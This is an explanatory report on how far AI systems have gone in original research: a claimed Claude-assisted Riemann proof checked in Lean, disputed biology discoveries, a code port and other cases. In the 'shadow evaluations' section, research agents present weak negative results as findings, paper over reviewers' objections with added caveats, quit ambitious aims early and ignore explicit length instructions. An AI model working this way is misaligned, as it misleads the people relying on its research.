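*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". A proof of the hypothesis establishes the conclusions of all these results. The hypothesis is also one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each.

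### The August result

In August 2026, Anthropic reported progress on a related question, the share of these zeros that mathematicians can prove lie on the critical line. Brian Conrey had pushed the figure past 40 percent in 1989, and three decades of further work added less than two percentage points. An unreleased version of Claude raised it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which tested ideas numerically and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

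Claude combined three strands of earlier research by human mathematicians. Its proof uses a quadratic form (a kind of many-variable expression) in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. It then uses two averages to show that many directions are positive. In the simplest inequality of this type, if a list of numbers has a positive sum S and their squares add up to Q, at least S²/Q of the numbers are positive. For example, ten numbers with S = 8 and Q = 10 must include at least seven positive ones, since 64 ÷ 10 = 6.4.

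Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the paper, two outside experts (one of them Conrey) examined it, and Claude helped produce a version that a computer could check. With these checks, the result is strong evidence that Claude can do original mathematics with almost no mathematical help. But the result was not two thirds of the way to a proof of the hypothesis, because even a figure of 100 percent would have allowed infinitely many exceptions, if they became rare enough, and a single exception would make the hypothesis false. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof.

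### The November proof and its verification

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had validated the August paper, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, but no paper that people could read.

Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof against basic logical axioms, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the steps. But Lean only confirms that the code proves the formal statement in the file, so people still have to check that this statement matches the intended problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

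Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any such proof (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered all four.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
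| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools matched it to Alpöge's theorem |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

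A machine can't settle the first question. Lean gives an infinite sum the value 0 when the sum does not converge, so a zeta function carelessly defined by the sum above would equal zero at every point with a real part of 1 or less. The hypothesis would then be a false statement about the wrong function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge did not write his own convenient version.

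For the fourth question, two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checks on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

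This is probably better evidence of correctness than most published theorems have. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians checked it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. The Lean communities could express "full confidence" in a much longer proof after one day.

However, they certified only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalized version, which covers a wider family of functions and gives similar control over, for example, the primes that end in 7. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, calls the generalized version "vastly more important" in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

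### How much of the proof was Claude's?

The certificate congratulates Alpöge and does not mention Claude, and no checking program could determine how they divided the work. The main evidence for that is Alpöge's note, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

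The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement about a simpler number system. Stepanov's method counts points by constructing a polynomial that vanishes several times at each one. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 that vanishes five times at each point can have at most 20 such points. The method uses derivatives to show that the polynomial vanishes repeatedly, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge says a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, can take the place of derivatives. Claude's contribution included the length of the chain, which is √X for a calculation about primes up to X.

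This account warrants caution. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge also works for the company that sells Claude, and he has not revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used.

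Still, outsiders agree that Alpöge's expertise mattered. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?*. Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since childhood and had spent years learning the tools he might need.

In August, Claude tried to prove the hypothesis without a mathematician to guide it and failed. This is the closest thing to a test of Claude without Alpöge, but it does not isolate his contribution. Claude may have improved by November, and Alpöge may have used much more computing power. He could also draw on new work by OpenAI, since his timeline of the proof begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November. The proof shows that Claude can surpass a very good number theorist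 on parts of an extraordinarily hard problem, but not that Claude could have solved the problem on its own, which Amodei's definition would require.

Developers do not agree on whom to credit for mathematics done by AI. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI names the company as author, Anthropic has listed Claude, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which holds that credit belongs to humans. But the Fields medallist Tim Gowers thinks no human should get credit for OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, although the model used difficult mathematics that people had developed.

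### A correct proof that nobody understands

Buzzard, who took part in the verification, says that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge did not publish Claude's explanation in ordinary language because he considered it unreadable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said the explanation was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking. It is apparently about 60,000 pages long.

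The Riemann proof may be much shorter on paper than its 17 million lines of Lean code suggest. Before Alpöge's release, Anthropic had used Claude to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages, but the Lean version has 13 million lines, because Lean needs every small step and much of the theory that Wiles could cite was not yet in Mathlib. At the same ratio, 17 million lines would correspond very roughly to a 170-page paper, though nobody knows how much of the Riemann proof consists of familiar theory. Alpöge also bets that most of what he produced is unnecessary and expects others to simplify it massively.

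It is also unclear how original the ideas are. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March that mathematicians value problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Keating's first impression is that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's work in October. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, says it is too early to tell whether the proof is a conceptual breakthrough or mostly applies existing techniques. If it mostly applies existing techniques, it would still be a great achievement, but mathematicians would have been wrong to treat the problem as a test of inventing new theory.

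Some mathematicians dislike how the proof appeared. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thinks Alpöge should have explained it better first, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, denies that it is mathematics at all and compares it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter and calling it mountaineering. Her objection is reasonable if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. Amodei's definition, however, is about what a system can do, so producing the proof counts even if it doesn't add to human understanding.

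### The rival proof and the Clay prize

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, considers the draft credible and without major gaps, and says it takes a completely different approach. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, according to Torres, and Masullo says the draft is not fit for submission. Nobody has checked it in Lean, and mathematicians were still working through it in late November. If the proof holds up, at least one living person was able to prove the hypothesis without AI. That would make Alpöge and Claude's proof weaker evidence of ability beyond the best human mathematicians, though Claude would still have been far faster.

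The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no journal had published a readable version of the proof as of December, so the institute could not award the prize before December 2028.

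The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". But the institute also says that reaching a rigorous human understanding will be arduous, and that the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. The Lean certificate addresses correctness but does almost nothing to bring about that acceptance.

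### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

The evidence for OpenAI's solution to another Millennium problem is less settled. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. The official description also accepts a proof that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved this forced version. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers showing that solutions to certain fluid equations can break down under such a force.

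A dispute over credit followed, in which Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports that others complained that OpenAI had relied on earlier research more than it acknowledged. The Clay rules allow the institute to include people who contributed earlier insights in an award. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted this rule and imagined the prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research programme led to the solution.

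OpenAI may also have benefited from a hint. It began its attempt on 1 September, the day after Alpöge posted a cryptic message that people at OpenAI took to mean Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. The rumour contained no mathematics, but believing that a problem is within reach makes it much easier to justify spending millions of dollars on it. A system working alone would have had to judge for itself that the attempt was worthwhile.

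In December, mathematicians had not yet verified OpenAI's solution with the same confidence as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. The Clay Institute still referred to "claims" that the problem was settled. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November, but it received little attention because the Riemann proof came out the same day.

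### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Counts of the results range from 377 in a Quanta article to 706 in Understanding AI, probably because people define a separate result differently. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, which make their claims much more secure than the others. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

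The most striking claim was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that allows zeros off the critical line but requires all of them to stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Keating had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. OpenAI published a 199-page explanation written by AI, and researchers have found many familiar ideas in it. Keating suggests that people had toyed with these ideas but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

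The October release may matter more for Amodei's definition than the Riemann proof does, because most of the results came from a single prompt, according to the Quanta article that Torres summarises. That is much closer to working autonomously than Alpöge's six weeks of expert guidance was. But the hundreds of successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model attempted.

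### Two tests with opposite results

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures success rates on fixed sets of problems. In July 2025, the best AI score on Tier 4, its hardest set of problems with known answers, was about 5 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set. But on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems, Astra solved only 2 within a fixed budget, and the other models tested solved none.

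Whoever wrote a Tier 4 problem has already solved it, so a solution exists and known mathematics is enough to reach it. An open conjecture, by contrast, might be false, or its proof might need ideas that nobody has had, and a system on a fixed budget has to decide when to abandon an approach. Near-perfect performance on Tier 4 problems is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would do on open ones.

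Two successes in 68 attempts at Erdős problems is a rate of 3 percent, but with so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 percent. The lead over the other models is weak evidence of greater ability, because if two equally good models solved two of the problems between them, there would be about an even chance that one of them solved both. A rate of 3 percent is not necessarily poor, since mathematicians had failed to solve any of these problems, and a Fields medallist with the same budget might well solve none.

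A developer could also make hundreds of discoveries with a low success rate. At Astra's rate, it would have to attempt about 13,000 open problems to solve 377. OpenAI used a different model in October and perhaps spent more on each problem, so its success rate may have been much higher. Either way, AI could transform mathematics while failing at most of the open problems it tries.

### What machine checking can and cannot show

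Mathematics is the easiest field in which to judge whether AI has reached Amodei's threshold, because other people can check a formal proof without relying on whoever produced it. Alpöge had a commercial interest, posted a confusing note and did not understand parts of his own proof, but strangers could still check it by running the code. In biology, any of these problems would be a good reason to wait for other laboratories to repeat the work, which could take months or years.

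The importance of the result was equally easy to judge, but only because mathematicians had spent 167 years establishing it. Lean can verify a trivial theorem as easily as an important one. If an AI system produced a new theory that nobody had asked for, a proof checker could confirm that its theorems were true, but people would still have to decide whether they mattered. The Riemann proof is therefore excellent evidence that AI can solve problems, but almost no evidence that it can judge which problems are worth solving.

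People disagree about how far AI's success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. *Understanding AI* suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and programming, so a system could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

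These views are more compatible than they seem, because wedding plans are hard to test. Developers can check mathematical work quickly, which gives them an advantage in training AI that they lack in most other fields. Programming is the closest to mathematics among Amodei's other fields, but a program can pass every test and still not do what its user wanted.

The Riemann case shows how narrow the ability can be. Claude helped produce a proof that had eluded mathematicians for more than 150 years, but Claude's written explanation of it was so poor that Alpöge refused to publish it. Explaining a proof is much closer to proving it than biology is, and writing is one of the five fields on Amodei's list.

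## What AI has done in biology and engineering

Dozens of people checked the Riemann proof on their own computers within a day. No program can check a claim about an enzyme or an engine this way. Someone has to run an experiment or build a prototype, which can take years, and experiments produce wrong results far more often than Lean does.

These errors matter more when an AI system supplies the hypotheses, because it can supply so many. Suppose that 1 in 100 of its hypotheses is true, and that a laboratory test passes 80 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. If the laboratory tests 10,000 hypotheses, 80 true ones and 495 false ones will pass, so only 14 percent of those that pass are true. Testing those again raises the share to 72 percent, if the errors are independent. A single success is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many other hypotheses the laboratory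 tested.

Testing times vary more in engineering. Programmers can often test software in minutes, although tests miss some faults. A chip designer may wait months for a factory to make the chip.

### AlphaFold and the 2024 chemistry prize

AI's best-known contribution to biology is AlphaFold, a system built for one task, predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory could take years. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on shapes that laboratories had already found, and in 2020 the second version won CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as the laboratory measurements.

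Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, and the other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. Biologists had been trying to predict protein structures for about 50 years, so AlphaFold did not choose the problem. It also cannot plan an experiment or decide which protein to study. The prize shows that a narrow AI tool can make Nobel-winning work possible, as X-ray crystallography did, but not that the tool is a good scientist.

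Nobel laureates also use such tools. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes how Doudna's team built a platform for generating gene-editing enzymes and used it to design one that can bind to and cut DNA. The AI made the team more capable, but the team set the goal and ran the experiment.

Jonah Cool of Anthropic, which develops general models, told Fortune (2026) in February that the company's approach differed from AlphaFold because it embedded AI in the daily work of research teams. According to Fortune, he expected agents to take over slow analysis and coordination so that people could make the discoveries. By September, Anthropic was claiming that Claude had made a discovery.

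### Predictions that survived a laboratory test

AI agents had already produced hypotheses that laboratories confirmed. In May 2025, FutureHouse reported that its system Robin had proposed a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People chose the disease and ran the experiments. Robin read the literature, suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, listed drugs to try, analysed the data and proposed the next round of experiments. Ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, made the cells clear more debris. This supports the hypothesis in cells, but does not show that the drug would preserve a patient's sight.

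That year, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested Google's AI co-scientist on how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which they had discovered but not yet published. They gave the system the question and some background, and within two days it ranked their explanation first among its hypotheses. They already had the laboratory evidence, so they didn't have to wait for new experiments to check the answer. However, one of the group's earlier papers contained an important part of the answer, so the system had much less left to work out than the years of research suggest.

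Anthropic ran a larger test in 2026, and outside companies measured the results. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. Many drugs work by binding to a target. Anthropic's staff picked 15 targets and wrote a long prompt, and the models then worked with minimal human involvement. They used specialist protein-design programs and could spend up to $10,000 per target on computing, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026).

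Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience made and tested the proteins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that more than 20 percent of the designs bound to their targets, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic considers typical. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports successes on 14 of the 15 targets.

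A higher hit rate mainly saves laboratory work. If a team tests ten designs for a target, its chance of finding at least one binder is 65 percent at a hit rate of 10 percent and 89 percent at a hit rate of 20 percent. With 50 designs, it would almost certainly find one at either rate. But the average covers targets whose individual rates ranged from 0 to 90 percent, and testing more designs may not help much with the hardest ones.

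The comparison with people is also rough. The typical rate comes from the field in general, not from experts who had the same targets, programs and budget. Most of the targets were standard and extensively studied, so Claude may have learned useful facts about them in training. Anthropic included two novel targets, which reduces this second concern a little.

Claude's contribution is also hard to separate from that of its tools. Adaptyv Bio, which has a commercial interest in the subject, divides such projects into three layers: a general model that plans, specialist models that design the proteins, and an automated laboratory that measures them. Claude did the planning. Researchers could test how much the planning helped by running the same specialist models with a simple fixed script and comparing the hit rates.

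Anthropic also reports that its biology laboratory determined the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle from prokaryotic cells (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria). Claude "helped at each step", which could mean it did most of the work or very little.

### The disputed enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its biology group, which it had formed that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Claude noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the enzyme's gene in viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR as an odd set of repeats, which explains much of the excitement about the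 discovery. Anthropic called the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) takes its details of the search from Anthropic's preprint, which other scientists have not yet reviewed. The team gave Claude Mythos 5 one instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and the agents added new tasks as they went. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions.

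| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Groups of reverse transcriptases found | About 200,000 |
| Candidate families of partner genes scored | 3,564 |
| Reports sent to people | 19 |

The discovery of ART began outside the main line of research, when an agent reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months to sift the data this way, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

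The laboratory evidence covers only a small part of what ART might do. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two checks. Anthropic's team examined data that other researchers published in 2022 on a virus that infects bacteria, and found many short RNA molecules copied from the repeats. These made up up to 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria, which also produced the short RNAs.

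So cells copy the repeats into RNA, as they would if the repeats had a function. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or what the system is for. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new gene-editing mechanism. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, says the results "don't demonstrate gene editing". Anthropic was more careful than Amodei and did not present ART as an established gene-editing technology, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*.

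Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. According to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a 2023 patent filing. His group, which nicknamed them "jumbotrons" after the unusually large viruses that carry them, had not published a paper on them.

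Mestre had also used Claude regularly for the last three of those years. He gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons, and he suspects that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists cannot read them, and that it knew of no published description of ART. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that seem to confirm how extensively Mestre used Claude but do not show what happened to the material afterwards.

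Anthropic had already acknowledged that earlier studies identified the enzyme itself. It credited Claude with recognising the repeats and a second protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Mestre says his group had found both more than a year earlier, had analysed the same 2022 data and had shared the results with Claude.

The overlap has several possible explanations:

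- Claude found the system independently.
- Mestre's material reached the model through training. He told elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that he had no proof of this and thought it the less likely of his two suspicions.
- Anthropic's scientists already knew about the system and steered Claude towards it. Mestre thinks this is more likely, but has offered no proof of it either.

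Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, says that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic's biologists could therefore have heard about them, though his remark is not evidence that they did. It also suggests that the field was close to publishing, and coincidences are common when several groups study the same kind of enzyme. Amodei says a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Mestre, however, doubts that agents could have found jumbotrons so quickly, because he argues that they are rare and that their RNA genes are hard to tell from random DNA.

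Anthropic could do a lot to settle this by letting outsiders read the full prompts and the agents' logs. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre shared his findings. If that model found the repeats too, training on his drafts could not be the explanation. A failure would be weaker evidence, because an older model might be worse at biology.

The dispute matters more for credit than for measuring ability. If Claude did find the repeats independently, the search is just as impressive even though someone else found them first. Mestre's unpublished results would then serve as an accidental version of the test that Penadés set for Google, though one that covers only Claude's ability to notice a promising pattern. Neither the agents nor Anthropic's scientists had worked out what the enzyme does, which is most of the biology.

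According to Anthropic, the agents also retrieved the 2022 data on their own, a task that can be difficult for agents. Luebbert and her colleagues asked several research agents, including Claude, to fetch sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the strongest did not consistently retrieve them accurately enough to build a reliable dataset. When the researchers gave the agents a tool that always returns the same answer to the same request, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. An agent's performance in biology can therefore depend heavily on whether someone has organised the data for it.

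### Novices with an AI adviser

AI agents cannot yet do most laboratory work themselves, so it matters how well they can guide people through it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models available in mid-2025. Without being taught the methods, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

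Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference. AI may have helped with parts of the work, since its users were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Sixty-nine percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. They did no better at a task that required choosing DNA sequences, and the models often gave them wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

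So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They would have needed roughly 1,200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.4-fold improvement in completing all three core tasks.

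The trial provides very little evidence about whether AI can do expert research. The methods already existed, so nobody had to form a new hypothesis, and beginners decided what to ask the models and carried out their instructions. An expert with the same model would ask better questions and notice more of its mistakes. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. The result is relevant to one part of Amodei's definition, the ability to direct experiments through other people. An AI needs to do more than know the procedure, because a beginner may not know which detail has gone wrong or how to describe it.

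### Porting Bun to Rust

Software engineering offers much cleaner evidence. AI agents ported Bun, a program owned by Anthropic that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. With one engineer supervising, they ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. A programmer who translated 500 lines every working day would need more than four years to do the same.

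This was a large task with an unusually clear standard for correctness, because the old version already did what the new one should do. The engineer could run both on the same tests and compare the results. When a test failed, the agents could find the fault and try again without asking anyone what the program was for.

The port falls short of Amodei's example of writing a difficult codebase from scratch, because Bun's designers had already decided what the program should do and how its parts should fit together. Tests can also miss rare faults, including some that only appear after thousands of people have used a program. Still, keeping half a million lines consistent is hard even with an existing program to copy, and the port is strong evidence that agents can finish very large jobs when they can measure their own progress.

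Claude has done similar work on the software that biologists use. Anthropic reports that an internal model sped up more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules by a factor of about four, in under four weeks. This work can also be checked clearly, because a faster program should make essentially the same predictions as the old one. It may help biology as much as some discoveries do, since programs that cost less to run let smaller laboratories test more designs, but it is engineering and doesn't require Claude to know which molecules are worth designing.

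### Good engineering, rejected papers

Agents do much worse when nobody can tell them exactly what a good result looks like. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked it to answer each question in a paper of its own. The submitted papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up their findings. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers.

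Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments, and internet access. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. But the authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The highest individual mark was 3 out of 4, for originality.

The two agents began well, with ideas that closely resembled the authors' own. They then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, about 7 percent of the available time, and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished early and spent less than half of the money, although they could see how much was left. They also ignored explicit instructions about the paper's length.

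The agents knew about the problems. They had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections that the authors did later and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to the text instead of running a better experiment. They lacked the skill of knowing what to do about a flaw, which appears to be separate from the skill of finding one.

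The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Any such bias probably did not decide the result, because the faults were serious and the authors were confident. A bigger limitation is that there were only two projects. An agent that succeeded at 40 percent of such projects would still fail at both 36 percent of the time. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw nearly all of the same failures. The choice of model or software is therefore a less likely explanation for the failures, but the repeat did not test a new research question.

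The test was also demanding. The researchers' own work had taken months, while METR's later measurements suggest that the best models can finish tasks of about a week half the time. Newer models may do better. But the agents did not run out of time or money, so the ability to finish longer tasks with clear scores would not obviously fix what went wrong.

### The share of research that Claude "leads"

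Anthropic's own figures are very different. The company says Claude now leads 26 percent of its AI research and development, according to a Business Today headline. That figure is for August and comes from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The figure for February was below 1 percent. Both figures count work that reaches a level Anthropic calls AL4, at which Claude leads but people still supervise.

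Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. This lets it rate a great deal of work, but Claude may overrate what another copy of Claude did, for instance by mistaking a confident report for a good decision. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to welcome a high number. Outside researchers could test the ratings by judging a random sample of the work without seeing Claude's verdicts.

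Even an accurate figure for the share of projects Claude leads can be misleading. If a company has 99 projects led by people and one led by Claude, and Claude then starts 34 more that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, it leads 35 of 134, or 26 percent. The extra projects could be valuable, but Claude would not have taken over any of the 99 that people lead.

The index does not contradict the two rejected papers, because much of AI research consists of running experiments, fixing code and making programs faster. Kirgis and colleagues also found that agents could do the engineering. A company can hand a quarter of its work to agents by choosing tasks that suit them. The index would be better evidence for Amodei's first property if it separated work with a clear score from work that requires deciding what is worth finding out.

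### Chips and materials

In the engineering of physical things, the best-known examples come from AI systems with a narrow purpose. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer programs by repeatedly modifying and testing them, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Engineers could check that the new circuit gave the same outputs as the old one before anyone made the chip, so the task was closer to porting Bun than to inventing a new kind of processor.

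In 2023, the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials, partly because its software had mistaken variants of known compounds for new ones. The robots had produced powders, but the chemists disputed what they were.

These examples are weak evidence of general engineering ability. Neither system could take a vague request for a better battery, choose a design, have it built and work out why the prototype failed. An AI would have to do all of that to meet Amodei's definition in engineering, and success with software is little evidence that it could do the last two steps.

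### Which stages AI has carried out

The table places the main cases on the five stages of research.

| Case | Choosing a question | Forming a hypothesis | Doing the work | Judging the result | Persuading others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | People | AI, for protein shapes only | AI made the predictions | Comparison with laboratory structures | People |
| Robin | People | AI | People did the experiments, AI analysed the data | AI and people | People |
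| AI co-scientist | People | AI, with useful background | People, beforehand | People | People |
| Protein binders | People | AI with specialist tools | AI designed, companies tested | Laboratory measurements | People |
| Enzyme system | People chose the type of enzyme, AI chose the lead | AI, if it was independent | AI searched, people did the experiments | AI chose what to report, people judged it | People |
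| Novice trial | People | None needed | People, some with AI advice | Independent assessors | None needed |
| Bun | People | None needed | AI, with one supervisor | Tests and an engineer | None needed |
| Shadow evaluations | People | AI | AI | AI, poorly | AI tried and failed |

AI has formed hypotheses alone in several of these cases, and it has done very large amounts of work on a computer. In every case, people chose the broad question. The enzyme search comes closest to an exception, because the agents decided which of thousands of leads to follow, but Anthropic's scientists had picked the family of enzymes to search.

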